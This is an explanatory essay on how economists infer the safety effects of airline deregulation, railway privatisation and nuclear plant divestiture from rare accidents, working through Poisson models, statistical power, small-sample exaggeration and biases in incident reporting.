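# Inferring the safety effects of market structure from rare catastrophic accidents

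## Market structure, safety and what the studies count

An industry's market structure consists of the number and size of its firms, how easily new firms can enter, any government control of prices, who owns the firms, and the resulting profit margins. Since the late 1970s, many governments have changed the market structure of airlines, railways and electricity generation, mainly to improve their economic performance. A single failure in these industries can kill many people, so economists have asked whether the changes made the industries less safe. They have mostly compared accident records before and after a reform, or between profitable and unprofitable firms.

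The worst accidents are so rare that a country could run its nuclear plants for decades under one system of ownership, and for decades more under another, without a meltdown in either period. That would not show that the two systems are equally safe. Researchers therefore count smaller, more frequent events and infer the risk of disasters from them. The problem is harder when studying the companies that build the most capable AI systems, because the catastrophes that people fear have not happened at all.

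### What "market structure" means in the studies

The parts of market structure can change separately. Economic deregulation removes government control over prices, routes or entry, and privatisation changes the owner, but neither necessarily produces more competitors. Savage (2003), in *Deregulation and Safety*, describes how the United States loosened its control of railroad prices in 1980, when North America had more than 40 major railroads. By 2003 mergers had left seven, so deregulation was followed by fewer competitors.

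Profits are just as hard to infer from the label "deregulation". Critics of airline deregulation feared that price competition would reduce margins and lead airlines to skimp on safety. But American railroads had been going bankrupt under price regulation, and their finances recovered once it eased. "Thin profits make firms less safe" and "deregulation makes firms less safe" are therefore separate hypotheses, and evidence for one can count against the other. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, a study of 35 US airlines, states explicitly that a link between profits and accidents does not establish deregulation's effect on safety unless we also know its effect on profits.

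Economists usually measure concentration, the degree to which a few firms dominate an industry, with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squared market shares of all the firms. Four equal firms give 4 × 0.25² = 0.25, and a monopoly gives 1. Few safety studies use this index. The literature on how deregulation and privatisation affect safety is also small. The OECD's *Safety and Regulatory Reform of Railways* (2010) describes two systematic reviews. One covered deregulation and safety in any mode of transport and found 25 usable studies, two of them on railways. The other covered privatisation and health or safety in any industry in the rich countries since 1945, and kept 11 of 13,532 candidate studies. Most of this work does not test whether an industry of five firms is safer than an industry of two.

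Most of the evidence comes from a handful of reforms in the United States, Britain and Japan.

The US Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 ended a system in which a federal board suppressed price competition between airlines and restricted entry to the market. New airlines appeared and fares fell, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) still set and enforced safety rules.

Japan privatised its national railway in 1987, and Britain began to privatise British Rail in 1994. Britain also split the railway up, so that one organisation provided the track and signals and many others ran the trains.

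Starting in the late 1990s, US utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that sell power in competitive wholesale markets. Economists call this divestiture. *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2012) reports that the industry also consolidated, until the three largest companies held a third of US nuclear capacity.

The nuclear sales thus changed ownership, price control and concentration at roughly the same time, so it is hard to tell which of these affected safety. Governments kept safety regulation in place in all of these reforms, as they usually do, according to the OECD report. The studies therefore cover market reforms under a working safety regulator, which limits how far their results apply to industries without one.

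### Why theory predicts effects in both directions

A simple model in Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, is a convenient place to start. Let S be the probability that a flight ends safely. The airline pays a prevention cost c(S) for training, maintenance and equipment, and this cost climbs ever more steeply as S approaches 1. If the flight crashes, the airline bears damages D. Its expected safety cost per flight is

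c(S) + (1 − S) × D.

The cost is lowest where one more unit of safety costs as much to produce as it saves in expected damages, or c′(S) = D. A rational airline never offers less safety than this, because adding safety would then save it money. It may offer more if passengers will pay for it.

D covers only the losses that the airline itself bears: the aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums afterwards and lost customers. Suppose a crash does $1 billion of harm and the airline is worth $200 million. Limited liability means that its owners can lose no more than $200 million. A measure that cuts the chance of a crash by one in a million per flight is therefore worth $1,000 per flight to society but only $200 to the owners. This gap widens as an airline nears bankruptcy, because its owners have less to lose. Savage describes the extreme case, in which a failing airline saves on maintenance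 and counts on bankruptcy to shield it from later claims.

Lack of cash can do similar damage even when a firm is not cynical. A firm that cannot borrow may put off maintenance that it knows would pay for itself. Prevention costs money now, but the crashes it prevents would have come at unpredictable times over many years, so an airline that becomes careless may see no change in its record for a long time. Passengers cannot see the difference either, so a firm can charge the price of a safe airline, provide less safety and leave the market before anyone finds out. Savage's 2003 paper adds the case of honest new firms that know the cost of training but not of crashes. For railways, the OECD report gives more weight to organisational problems. When one company owns the track and another runs the trains, responsibilities can be unclear and safety-critical information can be lost between them.

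The arguments on the other side also work through D. Insurers can charge a dangerous airline more, employees can demand higher wages and passengers can go elsewhere. *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991) reviews attempts to measure these penalties. After 62 crashes with passengers on board between 1962 and 1985, the airline's share price fell by an average of about 1.3 per cent on the next trading day and 1.5 per cent over two days. Another study found that an airline at fault paid extra liability premiums over the next five years totalling roughly 90 per cent of one year's premium. Demand hardly reacted to crashes before deregulation. After 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the airline seems to have lost the equivalent of 10 to 15 per cent of one month's traffic, though the estimate is barely distinguishable from zero.

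Thirteen crashes are too few to show that competition made passengers quicker to punish a crash. The estimates of the penalty are also hard to reconcile, since the lost traffic implies more than $100 million of lost revenue per crash, while shareholders lost about $12 million on average in the larger sample. The penalty is probably real, but its size is unknown.

For nuclear power, the most important argument concerns lost output. Hausman (2014) recounts in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* that when US plants were sold, some policymakers expected the new owners to ignore safety and others expected them to manage the reactors better. Better management was plausible because safety problems cause shutdowns, and the new owners had more to lose from a shutdown. Under traditional price regulation, a utility could largely pass its costs on to customers, so an idle reactor did it little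 harm. A company that sells at the market price loses the revenue. A 2,000-megawatt plant that sells power at $60 per megawatt-hour takes in $120,000 an hour, so three weeks of unplanned shutdown would cost its owner about $60 million.

Hausman (2014), summarizing the same research for a general audience, attaches conditions to this. The mechanism works only if a regulator can order an unsafe plant to shut. It may fail at a plant that is about to close anyway, with few future profits to protect. It also does not cover the full cost of a catastrophe, because the law limits what the owner has to pay. Dubin and Rothwell (1987), in *Preparing for the Improbable*, put the sum that US plants then had to maintain under the Price-Anderson Act, the federal law on nuclear liability, at about $660 million. A severe accident could do far more harm than that. So an owner can have strong reasons to prevent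 the ordinary failures that stop production and much weaker reasons, relative to the harm, to prevent a disaster. This matters for what follows because the ordinary failures are the ones researchers can count.

Theory alone cannot settle the question. Rose's 1991 review points out that none of the models requires a link between a firm's finances and its safety. Safety rules can also weaken any such link, since a firm that would prefer to spend less than the rules require may spend the legal minimum whatever its profits. Rose suggests this as one reason profits might matter less at large airlines, which the FAA may watch more closely.

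### Counting accidents

Rose defines an airline accident as an event that causes death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. An incident is a hazardous event without those consequences. On a railway, a collision is an accident, while a train passing a red signal without hitting anything is an incident. Incidents are much more common. The airlines in Rose's sample had about 3 accidents per million departures in 1980–86 and reported 87 incidents per million in 1981–86.

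A busy airline has more chances to crash than a small one, so researchers calculate an accident rate by dividing the number of accidents by exposure, the amount of activity during which accidents could happen. The right unit of exposure depends on where the danger lies. Risk in the air rises roughly with the number of take-offs, so researchers usually count accidents "per million departures". For railways they use train-kilometres, and for nuclear plants they use reactor-years, where one reactor-year is one reactor in service for one year.

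Even a perfectly constant accident rate produces an uneven record. The standard description of this is the Poisson model, which applies to rare events that happen independently of one another. If λ is the accident rate and T the exposure, the expected number of accidents is μ = λT, and the probability of seeing exactly k accidents is

P(k) = μᵏ exp(−μ) / k!

An airline with 400,000 departures a year and a true rate of 3 accidents per million departures should expect μ = 1.2 accidents a year. The formula gives a 30 per cent chance of no accidents in a given year, 36 per cent for one, 22 per cent for two and 12 per cent for three or more. The airline could therefore have no accidents one year and three the next without any change in how safely it flies.

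In a Poisson model the variance, a measure of spread, equals the mean. Here both are 1.2, so the standard deviation is about 1.1, nearly as large as the mean being estimated. Real data can have a higher variance, for instance when a design fault shared by many aircraft makes accidents cluster. In Rose's sample the average airline had 1.348 accidents a year with a standard deviation of 1.939, so the variance was almost three times the mean. But the sample mixes large airlines with small ones and 1957 with 1986, so this gap alone is not evidence against the model. After allowing for such differences, Rose tested whether the variance and mean were equal and could not reject equality. Fatal accidents were rarer, at 0.165 per airline per year, or about one every six years.

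To bring in market structure, researchers let the rate depend on it:

λ = exp(β₀ + β₁m + other factors)

Here m might be an airline's profit margin last year, or a variable that is 0 before a reform and 1 after it. The exponential keeps the rate positive. For a reform, exp(β₁) is the rate ratio, the accident rate under the new market structure divided by the rate under the old one, with the other factors held equal. A ratio of 1 means no effect. A β₁ of 0.10 means a ratio of about 1.105, or 10.5 per cent more accidents for the same amount of flying.

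### The chain from a market reform to a catastrophe

Researchers estimate β₁ to learn whether a change in the market makes a disaster more likely. Every study relies on the same four assumptions, any of which could be false: that market structure changes how firms behave, that their behaviour changes the rate of small failures, that small failures change the rate of accidents, and that the risk of catastrophe can be inferred from accidents. Some studies start with incidents or accidents and take the earlier steps as given.

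Firms might not change their behaviour, either because safety rules prevent them from doing so or because the pressures for and against safety roughly cancel out. They might also change it for reasons unrelated to the market, such as a new rule that takes effect in the same year.

Changes in a firm's behaviour may not show up as failures. One study in Rose's 1991 review followed 42 jet engines and found that airlines waited longer between shop visits after deregulation, with no effect on the probability that an engine shut down. The old schedule may have been wasteful, but complex systems also have several layers of defence, and a firm can remove one without any visible result until the others fail together. Savage calls the production of safety "somewhat of a black box", meaning that airlines themselves cannot say exactly how a given cut affects the risk.

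Small failures are weak evidence about the risk of accidents, partly because the two can have different causes. Rose notes that most airline accidents come from factors the airline controls or influences, such as crew error and poor maintenance, whereas incidents include many mistakes by air traffic controllers. A careful airline may also report more of its incidents than a careless one, and so appear less safe.

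The last link has the least evidence behind it. Hausman says that the risk of a catastrophic event at a nuclear plant is not directly measurable, and that the study's safety measures are "presumed to be positively correlated with the risk of disaster". That presumption is reasonable where disasters grow out of the same faults as everyday trouble, but much less so where they do not. A pump that keeps tripping the reactor costs the owner money every year, so the owner will fix it, but a flood wall that is too low costs nothing until the flood comes. A market reform could improve the pumps and leave the wall as it was, or even take money from the wall to pay for the pumps, and every count of small failures would show an improvement.

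## How many accidents a study needs

Researchers would not need to rely on small failures if they had enough accidents to compare directly. The number needed depends on the size of the effect and can be calculated from the Poisson model.

Suppose an industry has *a* accidents before a reform and *b* accidents after it, with the same exposure in both periods. The estimated rate ratio is b/a. Researchers work with its natural logarithm, so that a doubling and a halving lie equally far from zero. A Poisson count of *a* has a standard deviation of √a, which is a fraction 1/√a of the count itself, and a small fractional change in a number is roughly the change in its logarithm. The log of each count therefore has a variance of about 1/a or 1/b. The variances of independent counts add, so the standard error of the log rate ratio is

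SE = √(1/a + 1/b).

The number of flights does not appear in this formula, so covering fifty million flights does not make up for having only ten crashes.

By convention, a result is statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme less than 5 per cent of the time. That requires a log ratio at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. A true effect of exactly that size would pass the test only half the time, because the estimate is as likely to fall short of the truth as to exceed it. For a statistical power of 80 per cent, the usual target, the true log ratio must be 2.80 standard errors from zero (1.960 + 0.842). If R is the true rate ratio and N the total number of accidents, the study needs

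N = 7.85 × (1 + R)² / (R × (ln R)²),

where 7.85 is the square of 1.960 + 0.842. For a 20 per cent increase the formula gives about 950 accidents, with some 433 under the safer market structure and 519 under the other. A 50 per cent increase takes about 200 accidents and a doubling about 75. A 10 per cent increase takes about 3,500, since halving a small effect roughly quadruples the accidents needed to see it.

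### What the real records could detect

Rose's 1990 study of 35 airlines is one of the largest of its kind. It covers 726 airline-years, each being one airline observed for one year. The average was 1.348 accidents per airline-year, or about 980 in total. Fatal accidents averaged 0.165 per airline-year, or only about 120 in total.

National totals are not much larger. Bylow and Savage (1991), in *The Effect of Airline Deregulation on Automobile Fatalities*, count 387 US air accidents in 1968–78 and 237 in 1979–89. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, an article against restoring price and route controls, gives yearly averages for the major domestic airlines that imply about 145 fatal accidents in 1955–77 and 49 in 1978–90. The Flight Safety Foundation listed ten major crashes of established US airlines on domestic jet flights between 1975 and 1989.

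The table shows the smallest rate ratio that a study of each record could detect with 80 per cent power. McKenzie's record is split at 1978, and each of the others is assumed to divide into two parts with equal exposure.

| Record | Accidents | Smallest detectable rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, Rose's 35 airlines, 1957–86 | about 980 | 1.2 |
| All accidents, US airlines, 1968–89 | 624 | 1.25 |
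| Fatal accidents, major US domestic airlines, 1955–90 | about 195 | 1.6 |
| Fatal accidents, Rose's 35 airlines, 1957–86 | about 120 | 1.7 |
| Major crashes, established US domestic jets, 1975–89 | 10 | about 11 |

The figure in the last row comes from exact probabilities because the approximation is unreliable there. With ten crashes and equal exposure, the split must be at least nine to one to be significant.

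Comparisons between individual airlines are even less conclusive. Czerwinski and Barnett (2006) report that differences in passenger death risk between airlines in rich countries are almost never statistically significant, and that even a lopsided split of crashes is unlikely to be. If two equally safe airlines with equal traffic had five fatal crashes between them, all five would happen to the same airline one time in sixteen, which is too often to count as significant.

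As flying becomes safer, researchers need data from more flights to observe enough accidents. Insurance Journal's *Commercial Air Travel Passenger Death Rate Continues to Decline* (2020) reports that Arnold Barnett of MIT found the worldwide risk of dying on a flight had been halving every decade and had recently fallen faster. If the rate of fatal crashes also halves every decade, the number of flights must double each decade to produce the same number of crashes.

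### When there have been no accidents

The formula for the standard error fails when one of the counts is zero, because the log of zero is undefined. But a record with no accidents still puts an upper bound on the risk. If the true rate is λ, the probability of no accidents in n units of exposure is exp(−λn). This falls to 5 per cent when λn = 3.0, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is −3.0. The 95 per cent upper bound on the rate is therefore about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

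If 50 reactors, roughly the number that US utilities sold, run for 20 years without a meltdown, they accumulate 1,000 reactor-years, and the upper bound on the risk is 3 in 1,000 per reactor-year. A country with 100 reactors and a risk that high would have a meltdown about every three years. Hardly anyone thinks the risk is anywhere near that high, but the record of these 50 reactors is too short to show that it is much lower. The evidence for that has to come from engineering analysis or from other countries' experience.

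Suppose the true risk of a meltdown under the old owners was 1 per 10,000 reactor-years, and a study aims to rule out a doubling under the new ones. By the rule of three, the sold plants would need 15,000 reactor-years without a meltdown, or 300 years of operation for 50 reactors. Even if their risk had not changed, they would have only a 22 per cent chance of going that long without one. Detecting a doubling with 80 per cent power would take 75 meltdowns, 25 under the old owners and 50 under the new ones. At these rates, each group would need 250,000 reactor-years, or 5,000 years of operation for 50 reactors.

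### Early studies that found nothing

The first economists to test whether profitable airlines have fewer accidents used much smaller samples than Rose did. Golbe (1986) compared 11 trunk airlines, the large carriers on the main US routes, over 1963–66 and 1967–70. According to Rose's 1991 review, Golbe found that the more profitable airlines had more accidents, but the relation was not statistically significant. *Financial Influences on Airline Safety* (Rose 1987) describes an earlier null result by Graham and Bowes (1979), who examined airlines' finances alongside their accident rates, maintenance spending and service complaints before deregulation.

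A rough calculation shows that Golbe's result provides little evidence about how profitability relates to safety. The major domestic airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year in 1955–77, according to McKenzie, so a four-year period would contain about 190. If, as Rose later estimated, each additional percentage point of operating margin goes with about 1 per cent fewer accidents, the less profitable half of the airlines would have about 12 per cent more accidents than the other half, given the spread of margins in Rose's sample. With 190 accidents, a study would detect that difference about 13 per cent of the time. About one time in five, it would find a difference in the wrong direction, as Golbe did.

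So Golbe's finding was unsurprising whether or not profits affect safety. Rose made the same criticism of the early studies in general terms. But by the same arithmetic, even a study with the larger sample of 980 accidents would detect a 12 per cent difference slightly less than half the time. When Rose split the data into ten-year periods before and after deregulation, the standard errors doubled and the results became inconclusive.

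Low power also helps explain why studies disagree. According to a BYU news release about a later study by Madsen, which covered 915 accidents, some earlier researchers found that safety improved as profits rose, and others found that it declined. Small samples would produce both findings even if every airline responded to profits the same way.

### The new airlines after 1978

Critics of deregulation feared that the new airlines would be inexperienced and short of money. *Airline Safety: The Last Decade* (Barnett and Higgins, 1989) found that in 1979–86 the death risk per flight on recent entrants was twelve times that on the established trunk airlines. The difference was statistically significant, but the estimate was based on three crashes.

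Higgins had worked through the data in an earlier master's thesis supervised by Barnett. The thesis, Higgins (1987), *Airline Safety: A Comparative Analysis*, covers 17 new airlines, against 19 in the later paper. It measures death risk by giving each accident a weight equal to the share of passengers who died, then dividing the total by the number of flights. The three accidents were:

- Air Florida in Washington in January 1982, in which 70 of 74 passengers died (0.95)
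- World Airways in Boston in the same month, in which 2 of 196 died (0.01)
- Midwest Express in September 1985, in which all 31 died (1.00)

The total is 1.96, over about 1.67 million flights, or one in 855,000. The established airlines' risk in 1977–86 was one in 10.6 million.

To check whether chance could explain the gap, Higgins calculated that the entrants would be expected to have 0.158 major crashes at the established airlines' rate (1.67 million divided by 10.6 million). The Poisson model then gives a probability of about 1 per cent for two or more crashes. The entrants made about 4 per cent of the flights in the data and had three of the twelve fatal accidents. This is some evidence of a real difference, but the size of the difference remains very uncertain.

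For an observed count of three accidents, the exact 95 per cent interval for the expected count runs from 0.6 to 8.8. An expected count of 0.6 would produce three or more accidents 2.5 per cent of the time, and an expected count of 8.8 would produce three or fewer equally often. The upper limit is fourteen times the lower one, and the interval does not include the uncertainty in the established airlines' own rate, which is based on nine fatal accidents.

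The result also depends heavily on which airlines count as new. Air Florida had flown within its home state before deregulation. Higgins counted it as new because its traffic grew more than fivefold afterwards, but did not count Southwest and two other former intrastate airlines, which grew less. If Air Florida is moved to the established group, the entrants' death risk is about six times the established airlines' instead of twelve, and the probability of a record at least that bad by chance rises from 1 per cent to about 16 per cent. Higgins also excluded the Arrow Air crash of December 1985 because the flight was a military charter, and calculated that including it would have strengthened the finding by cutting the probability to about a tenth of 1 per cent.

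*Deregulation's Impact On Airline Safety* (Oster and Zorn, 1987) used a broader group than Higgins. Its "other jet carriers" included former charter and intrastate airlines such as Southwest, and made about 3.3 million flights in 1979–85, twice as many as Higgins's entrants. They had three fatal accidents, evidently the same three that Higgins's entrants had. Their rate was 0.90 per million departures, against 0.22 for the trunk airlines. Dividing the limits of 0.6 and 8.8 accidents by 3.3 million flights gives an interval of about 0.19 to 2.6 per million, which just includes the trunk airlines' rate. Over Higgins's 1.67 million flights, the same three accidents give an interval that excludes it.

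Changing the measure has an even larger effect. Oster and Zorn also counted passenger deaths per million boardings, and found almost the same rate for the newcomers (0.42) as for the trunk airlines (0.38). The trunk airlines had fewer fatal accidents for the amount they flew, but a few of those accidents killed well over a hundred people each. The same crashes can make the new airlines look about as safe as the trunk airlines, four times as dangerous or twelve times as dangerous, depending on the measure and on which airlines count as new.

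Researchers who counted all accidents, fatal or not, mostly found entrants no worse:

- Oster and Zorn's newcomers had 3.31 accidents per million departures against 2.38 for the trunk airlines, a difference that was not significant.
- Kanafani and Keeler (1989) studied 25 entrants in 1982–85. They had a higher average accident rate than established airlines, McKenzie reports, but again not significantly so. Rose's 1991 review suggests that the enormous variation among the entrants may be part of the reason.
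- Evans (1989) analysed 105 airlines and found that entrants had roughly half the accident rate of established ones, other things equal. Evans thought that regulators might have watched the newcomers more closely.

These findings are only partly reassuring. Oster and Zorn's rate of 3.31 accidents per million departures is based on eleven accidents. The exact interval for that count is 5.5 to 19.7, or about 1.7 to 5.9 accidents per million departures, so the newcomers could have been more than twice as dangerous as the trunk airlines. The null results also don't contradict Barnett and Higgins, since new airlines might have an ordinary number of accidents but a high share of deadly ones. Rose's review cites some support for this from Rose's own data, in which less experienced airlines had more fatal accidents but not clearly more accidents overall.

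A perfect record is weak evidence too. Only three of the 19 entrants had any passenger deaths, each in a single crash, but this doesn't show that the danger lay with a few bad airlines, because most of the entrants made too few flights to reveal their risk. People Express, the busiest entrant, made about 523,000 flights without a passenger death. An airline with the entrants' average risk would have had a 54 per cent chance of doing the same over that many flights.

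Barnett and Higgins concluded that the entrants had cut recent progress in domestic jet safety by nearly half. McKenzie objected that this assumes deregulation did nothing to make the established airlines safer. The estimate also depends on the measure used. According to figures in Rose's review, domestic jet travel went from one death per 2.5 million flights in 1971–78 to one per 7.4 million in 1979–86, and would have reached one per 11.8 million without the entrants. The entrants therefore removed about half of the possible gain in flights per death. But the risk of death per flight, which matters more to a passenger, fell from 0.40 to 0.14 per million flights when it could have fallen to 0.08, so the entrants removed about a sixth of the possible reduction in risk.

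### Why significant results from small samples are too large

Low power is a reason to distrust both studies that find no effect and the size of the effect in studies that find one. The entrants are an example of the second problem. At the established airlines' rate, their expected number of major crashes was 0.158. One crash would not have been significant, because chance alone would produce at least one about 15 per cent of the time. Two crashes would have been significant, but two is more than twelve times 0.158, so the smallest excess that could have passed the test was about twelvefold.

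If the entrants had really been three times as dangerous, their expected number of major crashes would have been 0.47. Higgins would have found a significant difference only if they had two or more, and the probability of that was 8 per cent. Even then, the estimated ratio would have been at least four times too high. The true ratio would have to be about 19 for the comparison to have 80 per cent power.

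The same thing happens to a lesser degree in larger samples. Suppose a study has 120 fatal accidents, divided between two market structures with equal exposure, and one structure really raises the accident rate by 20 per cent. The standard error of the log ratio is 0.18, and the study has a 17 per cent chance of a significant result. An estimated increase has to exceed 43 per cent to be significant, which is more than twice the true increase. Significant estimates of an increase would typically be close to 60 per cent. If journals and newspapers pay more attention to significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated estimates.

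Dividing a small sample by cause makes this worse, because every extra comparison is another chance for a random difference to look significant. Oster and Zorn sorted accidents into eight causes and found that the newcomers had significantly higher rates than the trunk airlines for two, pilot error and air traffic control. The newcomers' rate for air traffic control accidents was twelve times the trunk airlines' rate. But their rate for each of the two causes, 0.60 per million departures, comes from two accidents, so both differences may be due to chance. Inexperienced crews might explain the excess in pilot error, as Rose's review suggests. It is harder to see why the government's air traffic controllers would be so much more dangerous to new airlines than to old ones.

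The same caution applies to the ten major crashes on the Flight Safety Foundation's list. Those aircraft were on average 84.7 per cent full, compared with an average of 59.4 per cent for domestic flights. Anyone who looks for something that ten crashes have in common has a good chance of finding it, and whatever they find will look striking, because only a striking pattern stands out among so few crashes. Full aircraft may still be more dangerous.

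### One reform, one date

National totals for accidents of all kinds are much more informative. Bylow and Savage report that the US accident rate fell from 6.5 per million departures in 1968–78 to 3.5 in 1979–89. These rates are based on 387 and 237 accidents, which give a rate ratio of 0.54 with a 95 per cent interval of 0.46 to 0.63, so flying almost certainly became safer. Rose argued in 1987 that industry totals provide a reasonably powerful test of changes over time, because the major US airlines were making more than five million flights and having 15 to 25 accidents a year. Rose added that this is less true of fatal accidents.

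Knowing that the rate changed is not the same as knowing what deregulation did to it. Rose fitted the yearly accident rates from 1955 to 1986 to the equation

ln(accident rate) = B₀ + B₁ × time + B₂ × deregulation,

where the last variable is 0 before 1978 and 1 from then on. The accident rate fell by about 6.4 per cent a year, and after deregulation it was somewhat below the trend, but not significantly. Rose's review extended the data to 1990 and again found no significant effect.

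The data cover millions of flights over several decades, but deregulation happened only once, in 1978, and other things changed at around the same time, including the dismissal of the striking air traffic controllers in 1981. If one of those events raised the accident rate by 10 per cent, it did so for all flights, so counting more flights would only measure the combined change more precisely.

Adding a term to the standard error shows how much this matters. Let τ be the typical size of the shifts in the log accident rate from one period to another that have nothing to do with the reform. If the two periods shift independently, then

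SE = √(1/a + 1/b + 2τ²).

Only the first two terms shrink as accidents accumulate. If τ = 0.1, which means shifts of about 10 per cent, the standard error can't fall below 0.14, however many accidents the study has. An estimated increase of less than about 32 per cent would then never be significant, and 80 per cent power would require a true increase of nearly 50 per cent. Nobody knows τ. Researchers can estimate it from how much the rate varied in earlier periods, but they have few such periods, and the arrival of jets makes the 1950s a poor guide to the 1980s.

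Research on road deaths shows how large this uncertainty can be even when deaths are plentiful. Cheaper flights after deregulation led some people to fly instead of drive, and driving is far more dangerous. McKenzie and Warner (1987) used a deregulation variable in national data on car travel and estimated that deregulation was saving about 1,700 lives a year on the roads. Bylow and Savage used 24 years of national data on intercity driving and estimates of how deregulation had changed fares and flights, and put the figure at 200 to 300. McKenzie's later, deliberately conservative estimate from government figures was 27.

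Tens of thousands of people died on American roads every year, so random variation in accident counts cannot explain estimates that differ by a factor of more than sixty. The researchers made different assumptions about what would have happened without deregulation, and a single reform gave them little way to tell which assumptions were right. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, criticised the estimate of 1,700 for this reason, noting that the oil shocks of the 1970s may have changed how people drove at about the same time as deregulation.

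When a reform takes effect nationwide on a single date, a study of its effects has closer to one observation than to millions, even if the data cover millions of flights. Researchers would learn more from a second reform at another time, or from a reform that reached different firms in different years, than from another decade of flying under the same rules.

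## Using incidents and maintenance records in place of accidents

Researchers can study incidents when accidents are too few, because incidents are much more common. The airlines in Rose's 1990 study reported 87 incidents per million departures, compared with about 3 accidents. At those rates, an industry that makes five million flights a year would have about 435 incidents and 15 accidents. A study needs about 950 events to detect a 20 per cent difference, so it could collect enough incidents in a little over two years but would need about sixty years to collect enough accidents.

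Researchers can also measure the effort that goes into preventing failures, such as how often an airline overhauls its engines. Each substitute has its own problems. Rose's study illustrates the problems with incidents, because Rose fitted nearly the same model to accidents and to incidents and got partly different results.

### Profits and accidents

Rose had no adequate data on what airlines invested in safety, so the study relates accidents directly to profits, measured by operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating expenses. The Poisson model uses the previous year's margin because a crash would reduce profits in the year it happened. The model also includes average flight length, the airline's accumulated experience, the share of its flights that are international and whether it is based in Alaska. A separate term for each year accounts for anything that made flying safer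 for all airlines at once. Alaskan airlines had about three and a half times the accident rate of comparable airlines elsewhere, and international flights carried a 35 per cent higher risk than domestic ones.

Rose estimated β₁, the effect of the margin on the log of the accident rate, at −0.969 (standard error 0.537) across the 35 airlines and 30 years. One more percentage point of margin goes with about 1 per cent fewer accidents. The 95 per cent interval runs from 2 per cent fewer to 0.1 per cent more, so the estimate narrowly misses significance at the 5 per cent level. An increase of 7.6 points, one standard deviation, would cut the accident rate from 3.42 to 3.17 per million departures. That is one fewer accident in every four million flights, which an airline with 225,000 departures a year would take almost 18 years to make.

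Rose compared each airline only with itself in other years, which removed permanent differences between airlines, such as better management. Good managers might both make money and avoid accidents, in which case extra profits would do nothing for safety. But the estimated effect of profits grew and became more precise in this comparison, which is fairly strong evidence against that explanation. In Rose's 1991 review, a profit margin five percentage points higher goes with about 5 per cent fewer accidents of all kinds and more than 15 per cent fewer fatal ones, though the fatal estimate is less precise.

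Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, offers a different reading. Three quarters of Rose's data come from before deregulation. In the 1960s and 1970s, richer airlines may have been quicker to buy second-generation jets, which were safer than the older ones. This would link profits to accidents within each airline's own record, so comparing each airline with itself over time would not remove the link. Higher profits would still have led to better safety, but that effect need not recur once every airline had the jets.

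Rose's separate estimates for the periods before and after deregulation are too imprecise to settle this. If the true effect in each period equalled the full-sample estimate, each test would have had only about a 15 per cent chance of detecting it.

The estimate, taken at face value, implies few deaths. Savage calculated that airlines recently in bankruptcy protection made about 960,000 flights a year in the mid-1990s, and assumed that they resembled airlines with margins two standard deviations below average. In Rose's model, such airlines have 14.8 per cent more accidents. At the industry's average of 17.7 deaths per million departures, financial trouble would cause about 2.5 extra deaths a year. Using Rose's estimate for fatal accidents, which is arguably more suitable for calculating deaths, would roughly triple that figure.

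### Profits and incidents

Rose's incident data cover 26 airlines in 1981–86, after deregulation, a period for which the accident data alone provided little evidence. The table shows the estimated percentage change in each rate for a one-point increase in margin, with the standard error in brackets. All the estimates compare each airline with itself in other years.

| Departures a year | Accidents, 1957–86 | Incidents, 1981–86 |
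|---|---|---|
| Under 75,000 | −2.8 (0.9) | −4.2 (0.5) |
| 75,000 to 225,000 | −1.8 (0.6) | −2.7 (0.2) |
| Over 225,000 | −0.7 (0.6) | +0.7 (0.1) |

Six years of incident data gave standard errors between a quarter and a half the size of those from thirty years of accident data. The differences between the size groups could have been due to chance in Rose's basic accident model, but they are very unlikely to be due to chance in the incident data. Among small and medium-sized airlines, higher profits go with fewer incidents as well as fewer accidents, which supports the accident results.

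For the six largest airlines the sign reverses. Higher profits go with more reported incidents, and the estimate is more than five standard errors from zero. It seems more likely that these airlines reported a greater share of their incidents when they were doing well than that prosperity made them careless, since their accident record does not support the second explanation.

Other financial measures gave mixed results too. Small airlines with more working capital or a better ability to cover their interest payments reported more incidents, but those with higher margins reported fewer. Rose found these results hard to interpret.

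The results for international flights are the clearest evidence that incidents can be a poor substitute for accidents. Taken literally, Rose's estimates imply that international flights had only 1 to 5 per cent of the incidents expected on similar domestic flights, but in the accident data international flights were 35 per cent riskier. Rose suspects that at least part of this gap is due to reporting, since the FAA learns less about what happens outside US airspace.

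Missing reports may not be the whole explanation. Suppose an airline raises its share of international flights from 5 to 15 per cent, and none of the incidents on those flights are recorded. Its recorded incident rate should fall by about 10 per cent, because its share of domestic flights falls from 95 to 85 per cent. The middle of Rose's estimates implies a fall of nearly 30 per cent. Either something else changed at the airlines that expanded abroad, or the model fits these flights badly.

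The standard errors may also be too small, because they are calculated as if incidents happened independently. If an airline tells its crews one year to report more, all its counts for that year rise together. Rose had 137 airline-years of incident data, and where reporting habits matter, the amount of independent information is closer to that number than to the number of incidents.

### Recorded incidents and true incidents

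The trouble with reporting fits into a short formula:

recorded incidents = true incidents × probability of reporting.

Suppose an airline has 100 incidents a year before a reform and reports half of them, so the record shows 50. After the reform it has 90 incidents, 10 per cent fewer, but reports 70 per cent of them, so the record shows 63. Recorded incidents have risen by 26 per cent even though the airline has become safer.

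If a market change multiplies true incidents by 0.9 and the share of them reported by 1.4, it multiplies recorded incidents by 1.26. On a log scale, these factors add, so a regression on recorded incidents estimates the sum of the market's effects on true incidents and on reporting. More data make the estimate of that sum more precise but don't separate the two effects. A large study of incidents can therefore give a narrow confidence interval around the wrong number, whereas a study of accidents too small to be conclusive at least has a wide interval that shows its uncertainty.

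In Rose's results for small airlines, a rise in margin of one standard deviation goes with 28 per cent fewer recorded incidents. By the formula, for reporting alone to produce that drop, an airline that normally reports half its incidents would have to report only 36 per cent when its margin was higher. For large airlines, the same rise goes with 3.5 per cent more recorded incidents, which an increase in reporting from 50 to 52 per cent would account for. Changes in reporting could therefore explain the increase for large airlines much more easily than the drop for small ones.

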